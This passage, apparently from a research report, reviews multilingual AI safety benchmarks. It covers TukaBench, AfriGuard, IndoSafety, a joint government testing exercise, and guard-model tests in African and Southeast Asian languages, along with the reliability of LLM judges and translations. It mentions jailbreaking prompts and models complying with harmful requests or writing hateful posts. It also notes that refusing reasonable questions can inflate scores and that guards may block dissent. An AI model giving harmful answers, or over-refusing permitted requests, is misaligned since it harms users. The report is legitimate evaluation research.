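The gaps range from 19 points for Gemma 4 31B to 44 for Llama 3.1 8B, far larger than the rise in harmful compliance in TukaBench. Most of these models are much smaller than the ones in that test, but the scoring also differs. Azime and colleagues told the judge not to treat an answer as safe just because it was too incoherent to help anyone. They call this "incidental non-assistance", which is close to what other researchers call deflection. A low score therefore reflects both harmful and incoherent answers, so Llama's 32.2 doesn't show that it gives dangerous answers to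 most harmful requests.

Both tests included Gemma 4 31B. In African languages, its safety score was 19 points lower in this test and its refusal rate was 13 points lower in TukaBench, where harmful compliance hardly changed. These results are consistent if most of the drop in safety comes from confusion rather than harmful compliance.

Anyanwu and colleagues recommend reporting comprehension next to any refusal or harm rate. A safety score alone can hide poor language quality. Gpt-oss-20b scored 47.1 for safety in African languages, better than Llama or Qwen, but only 6.4 for language quality. It may often have refused in English or in broken sentences, which keeps a user from harm but gives someone who reads only Oromo little explanation.

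The 4B version of AfriqueQwen, which is adapted to African languages, scored about 15 points higher than Qwen3.5 4B for safety in African languages and 8 points lower in English. The adaptation may have made the model somewhat less safe in English but safer overall for the people it is meant to serve. The scores can't show how much of the improvement came from better refusals and how much from better comprehension.

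AfriGuard is probably easier for models than real use, because Grok was instructed to produce plainly harmless requests and extremely dangerous ones. Real conversations contain many requests that fall in between, which models may handle worse.

### Indonesian and its regional languages

For IndoSafety, researchers wrote 321 requests on specifically Indonesian subjects, including traditional beliefs, disputed history, ethnic stereotypes and misuse of Pancasila, the state philosophy. They used QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, to help expand these to 1,042, and people checked every one. The comparison across language varieties uses 500 requests, some of them not specific to Indonesia, in formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Native speakers corrected all the translations.

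GPT-4o judged the answers. These are the percentages that it found unsafe, with a dash where the researchers judged that a model didn't support the language:

| Model | Formal Indonesian | Colloquial Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 4.8 | – | – |
| SeaLLMs v3 7B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 14.0 | – |
| SEA-LION v3 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 11.4 | 13.2 | – | – |
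| Sahabat-AI 9B | 13.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.0 | 18.2 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 19.8 | – | – |
| Sailor2 8B | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 |

Sahabat-AI gave unsafe answers about twice as often in Javanese as in formal Indonesian, and more often still in Sundanese. The model was built to support both languages, so limited coverage doesn't fully explain the result. The rate also rose from 13.6% in formal Indonesian to 19.8% in colloquial Indonesian. A test written only in formal Indonesian would leave out the colloquial language many people use with chatbots.

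Most worryingly, Sahabat-AI gave unsafe answers in formal Indonesian about three times as often as Gemma 2, the model family it descends from. This fits the concern that each round of further training can weaken safety, though Sahabat-AI's developers may have started from a version of Gemma that lacked Google's full safety tuning. Sailor2, which is built on Qwen, also did much worse than either Qwen model. But SeaLLMs was safer than both, so regional training doesn't always make a model less safe.

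In this study, "unsafe" covers more than harmful compliance. It can include presenting a supernatural claim as scientific fact or treating one side of a historical dispute as settled. Azmi and colleagues also expect models to refuse to advocate regional separatism. Many Indonesians would agree, but some people in Papua might see that as a political position rather than a safety rule. A test built with native speakers may therefore not represent everyone who lives there. The study has no English version of the 500 requests, so nobody can calculate a refusal gap from it.

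### Hateful content in Singapore's languages

*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tested models in English, Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, Singapore's English-based vernacular. It used collections of hateful statements, including one written for Singapore. In one task, the model replied to a person who had made a hateful statement. In another, it had to write a social-media post with the same message. GPT-4o mini then labelled the output as hateful or not.

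Replies were rarely hateful when the models saw no examples first. Qwen's rate was 0.3% in Malay and zero in Tamil, and Llama's was 1.9% and 4.0%. The highest was 14.6%, for SeaLLM in Tamil. Writing posts produced far worse results:

| Model | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.1% | 36.3% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 36.2% |
| SEA-LION v2 | 10.2% | 17.6% | 23.3% | 28.2% | 33.8% |
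| SeaLLM v3 7B | 9.4% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 39.0% | 36.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 57.1% | 53.5% | 49.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.2% | 54.3% | 75.3% | 69.6% | 57.0% |

A shortage of training text can't explain all of this. Llama did worst in Chinese, which has plenty of text online, and Qwen was as likely to write a hateful post in Singlish as in Tamil. Singlish shares much of its vocabulary with English, so Qwen could presumably interpret most of it, but its safety training didn't hold as well as in standard English.

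The English results are hard to compare with the others. The English statements seem to come from an older general collection, while the others use groups and slurs from Singapore, so the local content changed along with the language, as it did in Faruna's Nigerian test. The number of statements also differs, from 2,563 in English to 1,581 in Malay. Comparing models within one language is therefore more reliable than comparing languages.

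A third task asked models to fill in a blank in a hateful sentence or answer that they weren't sure. Mistral chose a racial group in 91% of the Malay sentences and 18% of the English ones. But 82% of its English answers were invalid, and Hu and colleagues counted those as neutral. Mistral may have seemed fairer in English mostly because it failed to follow the answer format.

### Chinese and Western models compared

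The country where a company trained a model is a poor predictor of how well the model's refusals work in local languages. In TukaBench, the two Chinese models complied with an average of 13.2% of harmful requests in African languages, and the four American ones with 16.2% (both calculated). Compliance rates differed much more between models from the same country. DeepSeek's rate was more than twice Qwen's, and Llama's was about twice that of gpt-oss. The refusal gap was 13 points for both Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, 22 for DeepSeek and 25 for gpt-oss.

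Rankings also change between tests. Qwen had the lowest compliance of the open models in TukaBench and wrote the fewest hateful posts in Malay. But its 4B version came second from last for safety in African languages in AfriGuard, and Gemma 2 was well ahead of both Qwen models in Indonesian. Model size probably explains some of this, since Gemma 4 31B scored 22 points higher in African languages than the smaller E4B.

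Llama models came closest to performing consistently poorly. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest harmful compliance in African languages among the open models in TukaBench. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest safety score in AfriGuard, the highest unsafe rate in Indonesian apart from Sailor2, and the highest rate of hateful posts in Malay. These results give developers reason to test Llama carefully, but not to prefer Chinese models in general, because DeepSeek was only slightly better in African languages.

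None of the four tests set out to measure political slant of the kind that the China Media Project found in Sunflower.

### The missing tests in Latin America

Latin America has much less evidence of this kind. In March 2026, *CLARIN-PT-LDB* reported that its researchers knew of no Portuguese test of model safeguards. They made one by translating the 939 requests in Do-Not-Answer, an English collection, and correcting the translations by hand. But the test is in European Portuguese, which differs from Brazilian Portuguese in vocabulary and grammar, and its requests weren't written around Brazilian institutions or crimes.

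*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) does provide figures for Brazil, from the developers of a small model for Brazilian Portuguese. On 218 requests, the model had a safety rate of 97.2% and gave one harmful answer. It refused 9.2% of harmless requests. These are good results for a model with about a billion parameters, though a single AI judge produced the labels. They show that a small Portuguese model can learn to refuse, but not whether Llama or Qwen refuses as reliably in Brazilian Portuguese as in English. *Lumen-bench* includes Portuguese instructions, but it tests models that operate software tools, not ordinary chatbots.

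The gap is wider for Indigenous languages. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no dedicated refusal test in Quechua, Guarani or Nahuatl, though one may have been published elsewhere, perhaps in Spanish. A developer building a health service for Quechua speakers therefore has no obvious refusal rate to consult. The African and Southeast Asian studies above don't cover Haitian Creole or regional varieties of Spanish either, though tests in those may exist.

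Akinode and colleagues paid speakers $0.50 for each prompt they translated or corrected and $0.20 for each answer they labelled. At those rates, the main sets of prompts in one language, plus labels from three people for each of 250 answers, would cost about $500. That excludes the researchers' time, and pay might be higher in Peru or Paraguay. Finding suitable speakers could be harder than paying them, especially for Quechua, whose varieties differ enough that someone from Cusco may not be able to judge whether a request sounds natural in Ecuador.

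## How reliable the scores are

Most of the rates in the last two sections depend on a language model's labels for the answers, translations of the requests, and samples of a few hundred requests or fewer. Errors in any of these can make a refusal gap appear where none exists, hide a real one or change its size. Several studies have measured these errors, and in some languages they are large enough to change the conclusions.

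### LLM judges and native speakers

Researchers often use a language model to judge answers (an LLM judge) because paying people to read thousands of them in Hausa or Amharic is slow and expensive. Akinode and colleagues checked their LLM judge against people on 1,500 answers, which five models gave to the same 50 harmful requests in six African languages. Three native speakers who had not worked on the translations labelled each answer as a refusal, harmful compliance or a deflection, and the majority label served as the reference.

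The table shows how often three judges chose the same label as the majority. GPT-4.1 produced the main TukaBench results. The last column shows the share of answers that native speakers labelled as deflections.

| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Opus 5 | Deflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% | 9.2% |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% | 9.6% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% | 22.0% |
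| Yoruba | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% | 38.8% |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% | 51.2% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% | 63.2% |

GPT-4.1 may have judged Amharic poorly because it has trouble recognizing confused answers, which are most common in the languages the tested models know least. Its agreement with people falls in exactly the order that deflections rise. This explanation is likelier than Akinode and colleagues' suggestion that the Ge'ez script makes Amharic hard to judge, since GPT-4.1 did almost as badly in Igbo, which uses the Latin alphabet. The two newer judges did slightly better on average but worse in Swahili.

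The Amharic result is even weaker than it looks, because a judge that labelled every Amharic answer a deflection would have matched the native speakers at least about as often as GPT-4.1 did. The Amharic answers were also hard for people to label. The three native speakers each chose a different label for 36 of the 250 answers, compared with 4 in Igbo, and the agreement rates leave those answers out.

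GPT-4.1 probably labels too many answers in African languages as refusals. In the full test, it labeled 61.1% of DeepSeek's answers in these languages as refusals, 18.5% as harmful compliance and 20.4% as deflections. Native speakers checked the answers to 50 requests and labeled 25.0% as refusals, 30.3% as harmful compliance and 44.7% as deflections. Those 50 requests may have been harder than average, but GPT-4.1's average refusal rate was at least 55% on each of the test's three sets. The difference is also largest in the languages where GPT-4.1 is weakest as a judge. In Swahili, native speakers labeled 66% of DeepSeek's answers as refusals, and GPT-4.1 labeled 71% to 88%, depending on the set. In Igbo, native speakers labeled 14% as refusals, and GPT-4.1 labeled 57% to 74%.

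The TukaBench averages in the previous section may therefore overstate how well refusals hold in African languages, and the true rise in harmful compliance may be larger than two points. The size of the error is unknown because the native speakers labelled no English answers and checked only one open-weight model, DeepSeek.

### How labelling errors change a gap

Suppose a judge only has to decide whether each answer is harmful. The share it reports is

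$$m = s\,c + f\,(1-c)$$

Here $c$ is the true share of harmful answers, $s$ is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. If $s$ and $f$ are the same in both languages, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by $s - f$. The judge then makes the gap look smaller but can't invent one. If they differ between languages, almost anything can happen, as these invented numbers show:

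| | True harmful share | Harm caught | False alarms | Reported harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10% | 95% | 1% | 10.4% |
| Other language, lenient judge | 20% | 60% | 1% | 12.8% |
| Other language, strict judge | 20% | 95% | 15% | 31.0% |

The true gap is 10 points, but the measured gap is 2.4 with the lenient judge and 20.6 with the strict one, even though both are right about nine times in ten in the second language. An agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show that a study's gap is accurate. Readers also need to know what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

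### The joint testing exercise

Government testers have published some of this information for two open-weight models. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test led by Singapore's AI safety institute, with safety institutes and other official bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi, Telugu, Malay and Swahili. The paper labels the models A and B in its results without revealing which is which, so a developer can't use the results to choose between them.

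The full test had 699 prompts per language. There were 251 jailbreaking attempts, which try to make a model ignore its instructions, 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. The testers measured acceptability, the share of answers that were safe and relevant, so an answer did not have to be a refusal to pass. An LLM judge labelled every answer, and people then reviewed the labels. When a person disagreed with the judge's label, the human label counted.

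On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of Model B's. Both models stayed within about 10 to 15 points of their English results in every language. The type of harm often mattered more than the language. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, only about half of at least one model's answers were acceptable. Protection of intellectual property was strongest in most languages. On privacy, Model A scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best other language, and Model B scored 14 points lower. In Swahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 points on a single type of harm.

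The judge's ratings differed from people's on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The rate was 5% or less in the other four languages, including Swahili and Malay. A shortage of training text can't explain why Japanese had the highest rate. The tests also differed between languages, since the Cantonese and Farsi versions left out the jailbreaking prompts, which caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages.

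The true disagreement may be higher. Japan's team notes that annotators could see the judge's verdict and which model had written the answer, and people who see a verdict first may be inclined to accept it. Most languages also had few annotators, and Farsi and Telugu had only one each.

Japan's team also published counts that show which way the judge was wrong. They cover 400 Japanese prompts on privacy, crime and intellectual property:

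| | Unacceptable, judge | Unacceptable, people | Refusals, judge | Refusals, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 41 | 81 | 67 | 152 |
| Model 2 | 11 | 30 | 150 | 224 |

The judge raised no false alarms, but it caught only 51% of the unacceptable answers from one model and 37% from the other. With this judge alone, the Japanese answers would have looked at least twice as safe as people found them. Across the languages, the judge and people disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, because the judge often treated the warning as enough.

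It also missed many refusals, the opposite of GPT-4.1's apparent mistake in TukaBench. Politeness may be part of the reason. Annotators observed that Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi answers tended to avoid blunt refusals, and in Farsi the judge detected a refusal only if it came at the start. In Swahili, the judge missed a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), yet overall it counted more refusals than the Kenyan annotators did. No single correction could fix all of these errors. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, sensibly recommends validating a judge separately in every language.

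Human labels can create gaps too, because each language has different annotators. In one case, the English and French answers were similar, but only the French annotator thought the details were specific enough to be harmful. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Still, Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers.

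Their acceptability scores, like those from simpler safety tests, can also count confused answers as safe. The Telugu annotator reports marking many answers as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question, even though the definition of acceptability includes relevance.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

Even with perfect labels, we wouldn't know why a model did worse in Swahili. In their May 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the causes with item response theory, which examiners use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions together. They treated each model as a pupil and each harmful request as an exam question. In the formula given in the section on paired experiments, $\theta$ is the model's general safety, $\beta$ is the request's difficulty in English, $\gamma$ is the difficulty a language adds to every request, and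 $\tau$ is the extra difficulty of one request in one language, perhaps because of a bad translation.

Suppose $\theta$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 0.5, and leave out the formula's other adjustments. The model then has an 82% chance of answering safely in English. If Swahili adds a general difficulty $\gamma$ of 0.3, the chance falls to 77%. If this request also has a $\tau$ of 1 in Swahili, it falls to 55%. A high $\gamma$ suggests the model needs more safety training in the language, while a high $\tau$ suggests someone should look at that request.

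Zhang and colleagues tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a collection of 315 harmful requests in ten languages that Deng and colleagues published in 2023. They gave each configuration every request ten times in each language, which produced about 1.9 million answers. Even after they allowed for the general effect of the language, 44% of the requests they compared were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was 17% to 27%.

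The 22 configurations for which English was the least safe language are Grok's 16, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. English was also the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations on another set of requests, and for 6 of 16 models when each model was counted once. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from one odd test or from counting the same models repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for it. It makes little practical difference for DeepSeek, because only about 3% of its answers were unsafe overall.

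The study describes all of its models as closed, but DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main chat models. However, Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek's API, which may apply protections that a downloaded model lacks. DeepSeek's result also depends on which requests are used, since in TukaBench it refused all 100 translated requests in English and far fewer in Yoruba.

The method should also work for open models, and the faults it reveals in the MultiJail requests affect any model tested on them. English can be the weakest language for open models too, as it was for Gemma 3 in TukaBench. The unsafe rates and the proportion of 22 in 61 don't carry over to open models.

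The method would also be less reliable for small open models, because it treats irrelevant and incoherent answers as missing data. This hardly mattered here, since only 0.7% of answers were invalid or missing. But three of the four models that Dahir tested in Somali gave unclear answers to more than 70% of harmful requests. Dropping those would leave the formula with a small and unrepresentative set of answers.

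### Translation errors

Native speakers translated MultiJail, but the translations still contain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The raters judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, which together make up 11% of the total. One translation had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Answering that question is harmless, but a careless scoring system could record the answer as a safety failure.

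Poor translations were linked to less safe answers. The average $\tau$ was 0.582 for poor translations and 0.125 for good ones. For a typical request, that difference would reduce the chance of a safe answer from 95% to about 85%. But if only 4% of requests were affected, as in a fairly carefully translated collection like this one, the language's average would fall by only 0.4 percentage points.

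Small word choices in translation also matter. In the joint exercise, an English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and sounds much more innocent, and the model's answer changed accordingly. An error like this can make a model seem less safe in Malay when it has only answered a milder question. Errors can also make a model seem safer, as when machine translations into isiZulu confused models that understood human translations.

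Even an accurately translated request can test something different in another language. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated MultiJail requests with extreme $\tau$ values and found cultural or conceptual mismatches in 12, including references to the FBI and American social security numbers. Some requests weren't clearly harmful in any language, such as one for advice on stopping criminals from using the writer's own credit card details. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless, so a model could improve its score by refusing reasonable questions.

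TukaBench had stronger checks than most tests, including two translators per language and regular spot checks, but only one translator worked on 293 of the 343 local requests in each language. The lead author then checked the local details by translating the requests back into English with Google Translate. That probably works for place names, but it is a weak test of tone and intent. The team had avoided using Google Translate to produce the Yoruba translations because it handles the language's accent marks unreliably.

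### Small samples and single answers

A test with 100 requests gives only a rough estimate of how a model behaves. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the measured rate and $n$ is the number of requests. For a harmful-compliance rate of 20%, that gives:

| Requests | Margin of error (points) | Test of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | ±21 | Faruna's Nigerian benchmark |
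| 50 | ±11 | TukaBench's human check, per model and language |
| 100 | ±8 | TukaBench's translated set; Dahir's Somali test |
| 343 | ±4 | TukaBench's local set |

Paired tests can detect smaller differences than these margins suggest, because they use the same requests in both languages. A model's exact rank is still unreliable when its neighbours score within a few points of it, and Migone's 79-language study showed that changing only the scoring rule can change the rankings.

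Perfect scores are easy to misread. Akinode and colleagues report that DeepSeek complied harmfully with 0% of the translated English requests, with a margin of error from 0% to 0%. They calculated margins by repeatedly resampling the observed answers, and resampling 100 safe answers can't produce a harmful one. A standard rule of thumb for zero events in $n$ trials puts the upper limit at about $3/n$, so DeepSeek's true rate could be as high as 3%. A perfect refusal rate also doesn't prove that safety training worked. One Hausa model in a later experiment had a perfect rate before any tuning.

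Asking each question only once adds another source of error, because at normal settings a model picks its words partly at random. Zhang and colleagues found that answers varied more in low-resource languages than in English, so a single attempt is least reliable in the languages of most concern. TukaBench avoided this randomness by making each model always choose the most likely next word. Its results are easier to reproduce, but they don't show how often a user would get a harmful answer by trying again.

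The joint exercise based its results on one attempt per prompt, after repeat runs in English and Japanese gave similar totals. This suggests that a language's average is fairly stable, though individual answers may still have changed between runs.

### Old tests and new models

Some recent evidence suggests that the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages, which Deng and colleagues found to be large in 2023, has largely closed in frontier models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a study mainly about Korean, repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. It covered 81,900 pairs of prompts and answers in all ten languages, including Swahili, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese. The gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.04 points.

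This is good news, but a new test would give stronger evidence. The requests have been public for about three years, so companies may have trained their models on them, deliberately or not. The Frontier Model Forum warns that translated tests can leak indirectly, because a model may have seen the English originals. Recent models still gave many confused or harmful answers to TukaBench's newer, local requests. The result also provides little evidence about the small models that developers can run cheaply, such as the four that Dahir tested in Somali.

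### Which languages researchers have tested

According to the Frontier Model Forum, most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 tests published between 2019 and 2026. Only 7 of the 27 safety tests focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 tests of general ability. Researchers have therefore already found speakers and collected text in many of these languages, but they have more often tested whether models can answer questions than whether they refuse harmful ones.

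Coverage by safety tests differs sharply between the three regions. Indonesian has one of the better tests, IndoSafety. Mustafa and Wu describe much of sub-Saharan Africa as largely absent from current safety tests, though TukaBench and AfriGuard now cover some of its biggest languages. TukaBench leaves out languages with very little text because its creators needed reliable translators and annotators, so its results probably understate the problems in smaller languages such as Acholi or Lugbara.

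Indigenous languages of the Americas are also largely absent. The review includes AmericasNLI, which covers several of them, but that test measures whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The other works in the review that focus on Latin America or Portuguese also measure ability. This fits the lack of refusal tests in Quechua and Guarani noted earlier.

A test can include a language without representing how people use it. Only 8 of the 37 works use only material that native speakers wrote, while 25 mix native, translated and machine-generated text. All but three cover only text, so they can't show how a voice assistant for farmers would behave.

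The review also scored each test from 0 to 2 on nine qualities, such as local categories of harm and coverage of dialects. These scores are only moderately reliable. The second author independently rescored 12 of the tests, and the new scores matched the originals exactly 51% of the time and were within one point 92% of the time. Scores on a three-point scale can easily fall within one point of each other, so small differences between tests mean little. The counts of languages and regions depend less on judgement.

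## Tests of guard models and harm recognition

A guard model labels messages as safe or unsafe, and the software around a chatbot uses the label to decide what to block. The guard can check the user's request before it reaches the chatbot, the chatbot's answer before it reaches the user, or both. A guard that checks only requests can't catch a dangerous answer to a harmless question, such as one about a child's fever.

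People who run downloaded weights have to add their own safeguards. The simplest is a system prompt that lists what the model should refuse, but open models may not follow it reliably. OpenAI found that its gpt-oss models were generally worse than its closed o4-mini at putting system prompt instructions ahead of a user's, and warned that developers may be less able to stop jailbreaks with a system prompt.

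Guards also depend on training text, and the languages they cover vary. Meta's Llama Guard supports English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, according to *PL-Guard* (2025). Thai is the only Southeast Asian language among them, and none is indigenous to Africa. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages, according to *Bielik Guard* (2026), but that count doesn't measure its accuracy in each one.

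### Missed harm and over-flagging

A guard can miss a harmful message or flag a harmless one. Recall is the share of harmful messages that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose two guards each read 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages. The numbers are invented.

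| | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 60 | 10 | 86% | 60% | 71% |
| Guard B | 90 | 65 | 58% | 90% | 71% |

The F1 scores are the same, but Guard A lets through 40 harmful messages, while Guard B blocks most ordinary conversation.

False alarms matter even more in real use, where most messages are harmless. If only 10 of 1,000 messages are harmful, Guard A flags 6 of those and 99 harmless ones, so its precision falls from 86% to about 6%.

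### Written rules in ten African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models could tell when a chatbot had broken a written policy. It covered Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, isiXhosa, Yoruba and isiZulu. The tests were based on questions from 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for each question. Llama and Qwen models then wrote one dialogue that followed the rules and one that broke them.

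In one example, a Nigerian user who has heard that pastors are rich asks whether to become one. The chatbot suggests that starting a ministry could be lucrative, which breaks the rules against presenting the job as a path to quick wealth.

The models judged the dialogues in three conditions: with everything in English, with the dialogue in an African language and the policy in English, and with both in the African language (full localization). These are some of the F1 scores:

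| Model | All English | African dialogue, English policy | Full localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

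The first three guards did badly even in English. If half the dialogues break the rules, as the way they were written implies, a guard that flagged everything would score 66.7. PolyGuard's scores barely change between conditions, but they all fall below 66.7, so this consistency is not much of an advantage.

These guards apply fixed lists of harms, which are unlikely to cover career advice about the church. *Bielik Guard* reports that Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 of 93.9 on a separate test of harmful answers in English. Its low score here therefore shows that the model is unsuitable for enforcing a local policy. The score is weaker evidence about whether the model would recognize a violent threat in Hausa.

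The general models and gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI guard that applies whatever policy a developer writes, were much better in English and lost 18 to 43 points under full localization. Most did better when the policy stayed in English. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 87.6 with an English policy and 76.5 with a translated one. A developer whose users write in Yoruba may therefore be better off with an English policy, but would need to test both versions to be sure.

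Poor translation probably explains some of the loss. Google Translate produced the African versions. An automatic quality check gave the Igbo dialogues an average of 92 out of 100 but the Igbo policies 43. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded any pair in which either the dialogue or the policy scored below 70. This cut the Igbo test from 388 pairs to 98 and the Nyanja test from 144 to 39. They chose the cut-off after one native speaker in each of four languages had reviewed 20 pairs, so nobody checked whether it suited the other six languages.

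The English scores may also be too high. Language models wrote the English dialogues on request, and even an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 98.0, which suggests that the violations were easy to spot. The Llama and Qwen models might have benefited from familiarity with their own families' style, but that can't be the main reason for the high scores, because DeepSeek did just as well. Translating the dialogues into Hausa and back into English would show how much of the drop comes from translation alone. Without that comparison, DeepSeek's 18-point drop is best treated as an upper estimate of the effect of language.

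Abdullahi and colleagues argue that larger models hold up better across languages. The evidence is mixed, since the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard beat the 120-billion-parameter version by 26 points under full localization.

### Safe or unsafe requests in AfriGuard

In a simpler task, Azime and colleagues had models label each AfriGuard request safe or unsafe. They report weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, weighted by how common each label is. The test has about as many harmless requests as harmful ones, so random guessing would score about 50.

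Nearly half the guards scored 53.1 or less in African languages, which is hardly better than guessing. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the other guards more often flagged harmless requests. ShieldGemma, Google's guard, did better with 9 billion parameters than with 27 billion.

The best open model was AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, the larger of the African-adapted Qwen models in the AfriGuard test, with an F1 of 90.6. Yet it scored only 55.1 out of 100 for safety when it answered the requests itself. It seems to label many harmful requests correctly but not handle them well. A developer could therefore have the model label each request before answering it, though Azime and colleagues didn't test this. Real requests would probably also be harder to label than AfriGuard's clear-cut ones.

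Naming the type of harm was much harder. The models had to choose one of ten categories, and even the best scored below 60. Sunflower Qwen3.5 27B, a newer relative of Sunbird's Ugandan models, scored about 55 in African languages and 58 in English. Models did worst on "ethical and moral risk" and "systemic risks". These categories are vague, and a request can fit several, so the low scores may partly mean that the models applied them differently from the annotators. The category still matters if a system is supposed to send a suicidal user to a helpline and refuse to help a fraudster.

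Azime and colleagues also trained their own guard from two copies of AfroXLMR, a language model for African languages with 270 million parameters. One copy labels requests as safe or unsafe, and the other names the category. Both were competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, which is more than 30 times larger. But they had an advantage, because their training requests came from the same process as the test requests, though the scenarios were different. They also read only requests, so they can't catch an unsafe answer.

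A second small model detects refusals and scored above 90, compared with less than 70 for an existing detector that wasn't trained for African languages. However, the new model reads the request along with the answer, and every harmful request in its training data came with a refusal, so it could have learned to predict a refusal whenever the request looked harmful. If so, it would miss the most important cases, where a chatbot complies with a harmful request.

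### General and cultural content in Southeast Asia

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) compared guard models in English, Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. The general part of the test has 600 requests and answers from English safety collections, which were machine-translated and then edited by native speakers. For the second part, native speakers wrote matching safe and harmful requests about local subjects such as festivals and public figures. The third part consists of requests for content that promotes things people are not supposed to do in a particular country. Four annotators labelled each of those requests as safe, sensitive or harmful.

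The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall over every threshold for flagging a message. A perfect guard scores 100. Random guessing scores the percentage of items that are harmful, so the bottom row of the table differs between columns. Scores are for requests, with the English score before the arrow and the average for the other languages after it. SEA-Guard's scores come from a later paper.

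| Model | General | Local subjects | Local taboos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 → 90.4 | 97.3 → 95.7 | 56.7 → 47.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 → 90.6 | 96.3 → 95.3 | 55.0 → 45.9 |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | 91.3 → 75.8 | 97.5 → 82.6 | 40.8 → 32.4 |
| Gemma-SEA-LION 27B | 90.9 → 88.5 | 98.2 → 97.4 | 65.4 → 64.7 |
| SEA-Guard 12B | 95.9 → 93.6 | 99.5 → 99.0 | 59.7 → 61.7 |
| Random guessing (calculated) | 58 | 50 | 22 |

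Local names and places caused little trouble when the intent was clear. Scores on requests about taboos were about 36 points lower on average than on general requests. Much of that drop may come from the mix of items, because far fewer of the taboo requests count as harmful, and the score from random guessing would also fall by 36 points. The results for answers are better evidence of a cultural weakness, because scores fell by about 21 points even though the share of harmful items was similar in both parts.

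Some of the labels are also open to dispute. One request was for a blog post arguing that it is acceptable to criticize Buddhism in Myanmar. Annotators marked it harmful, while Llama Guard labelled it safe. Many people would also call it safe. A guard that matched the annotators perfectly might block political or religious dissent along with real harm.

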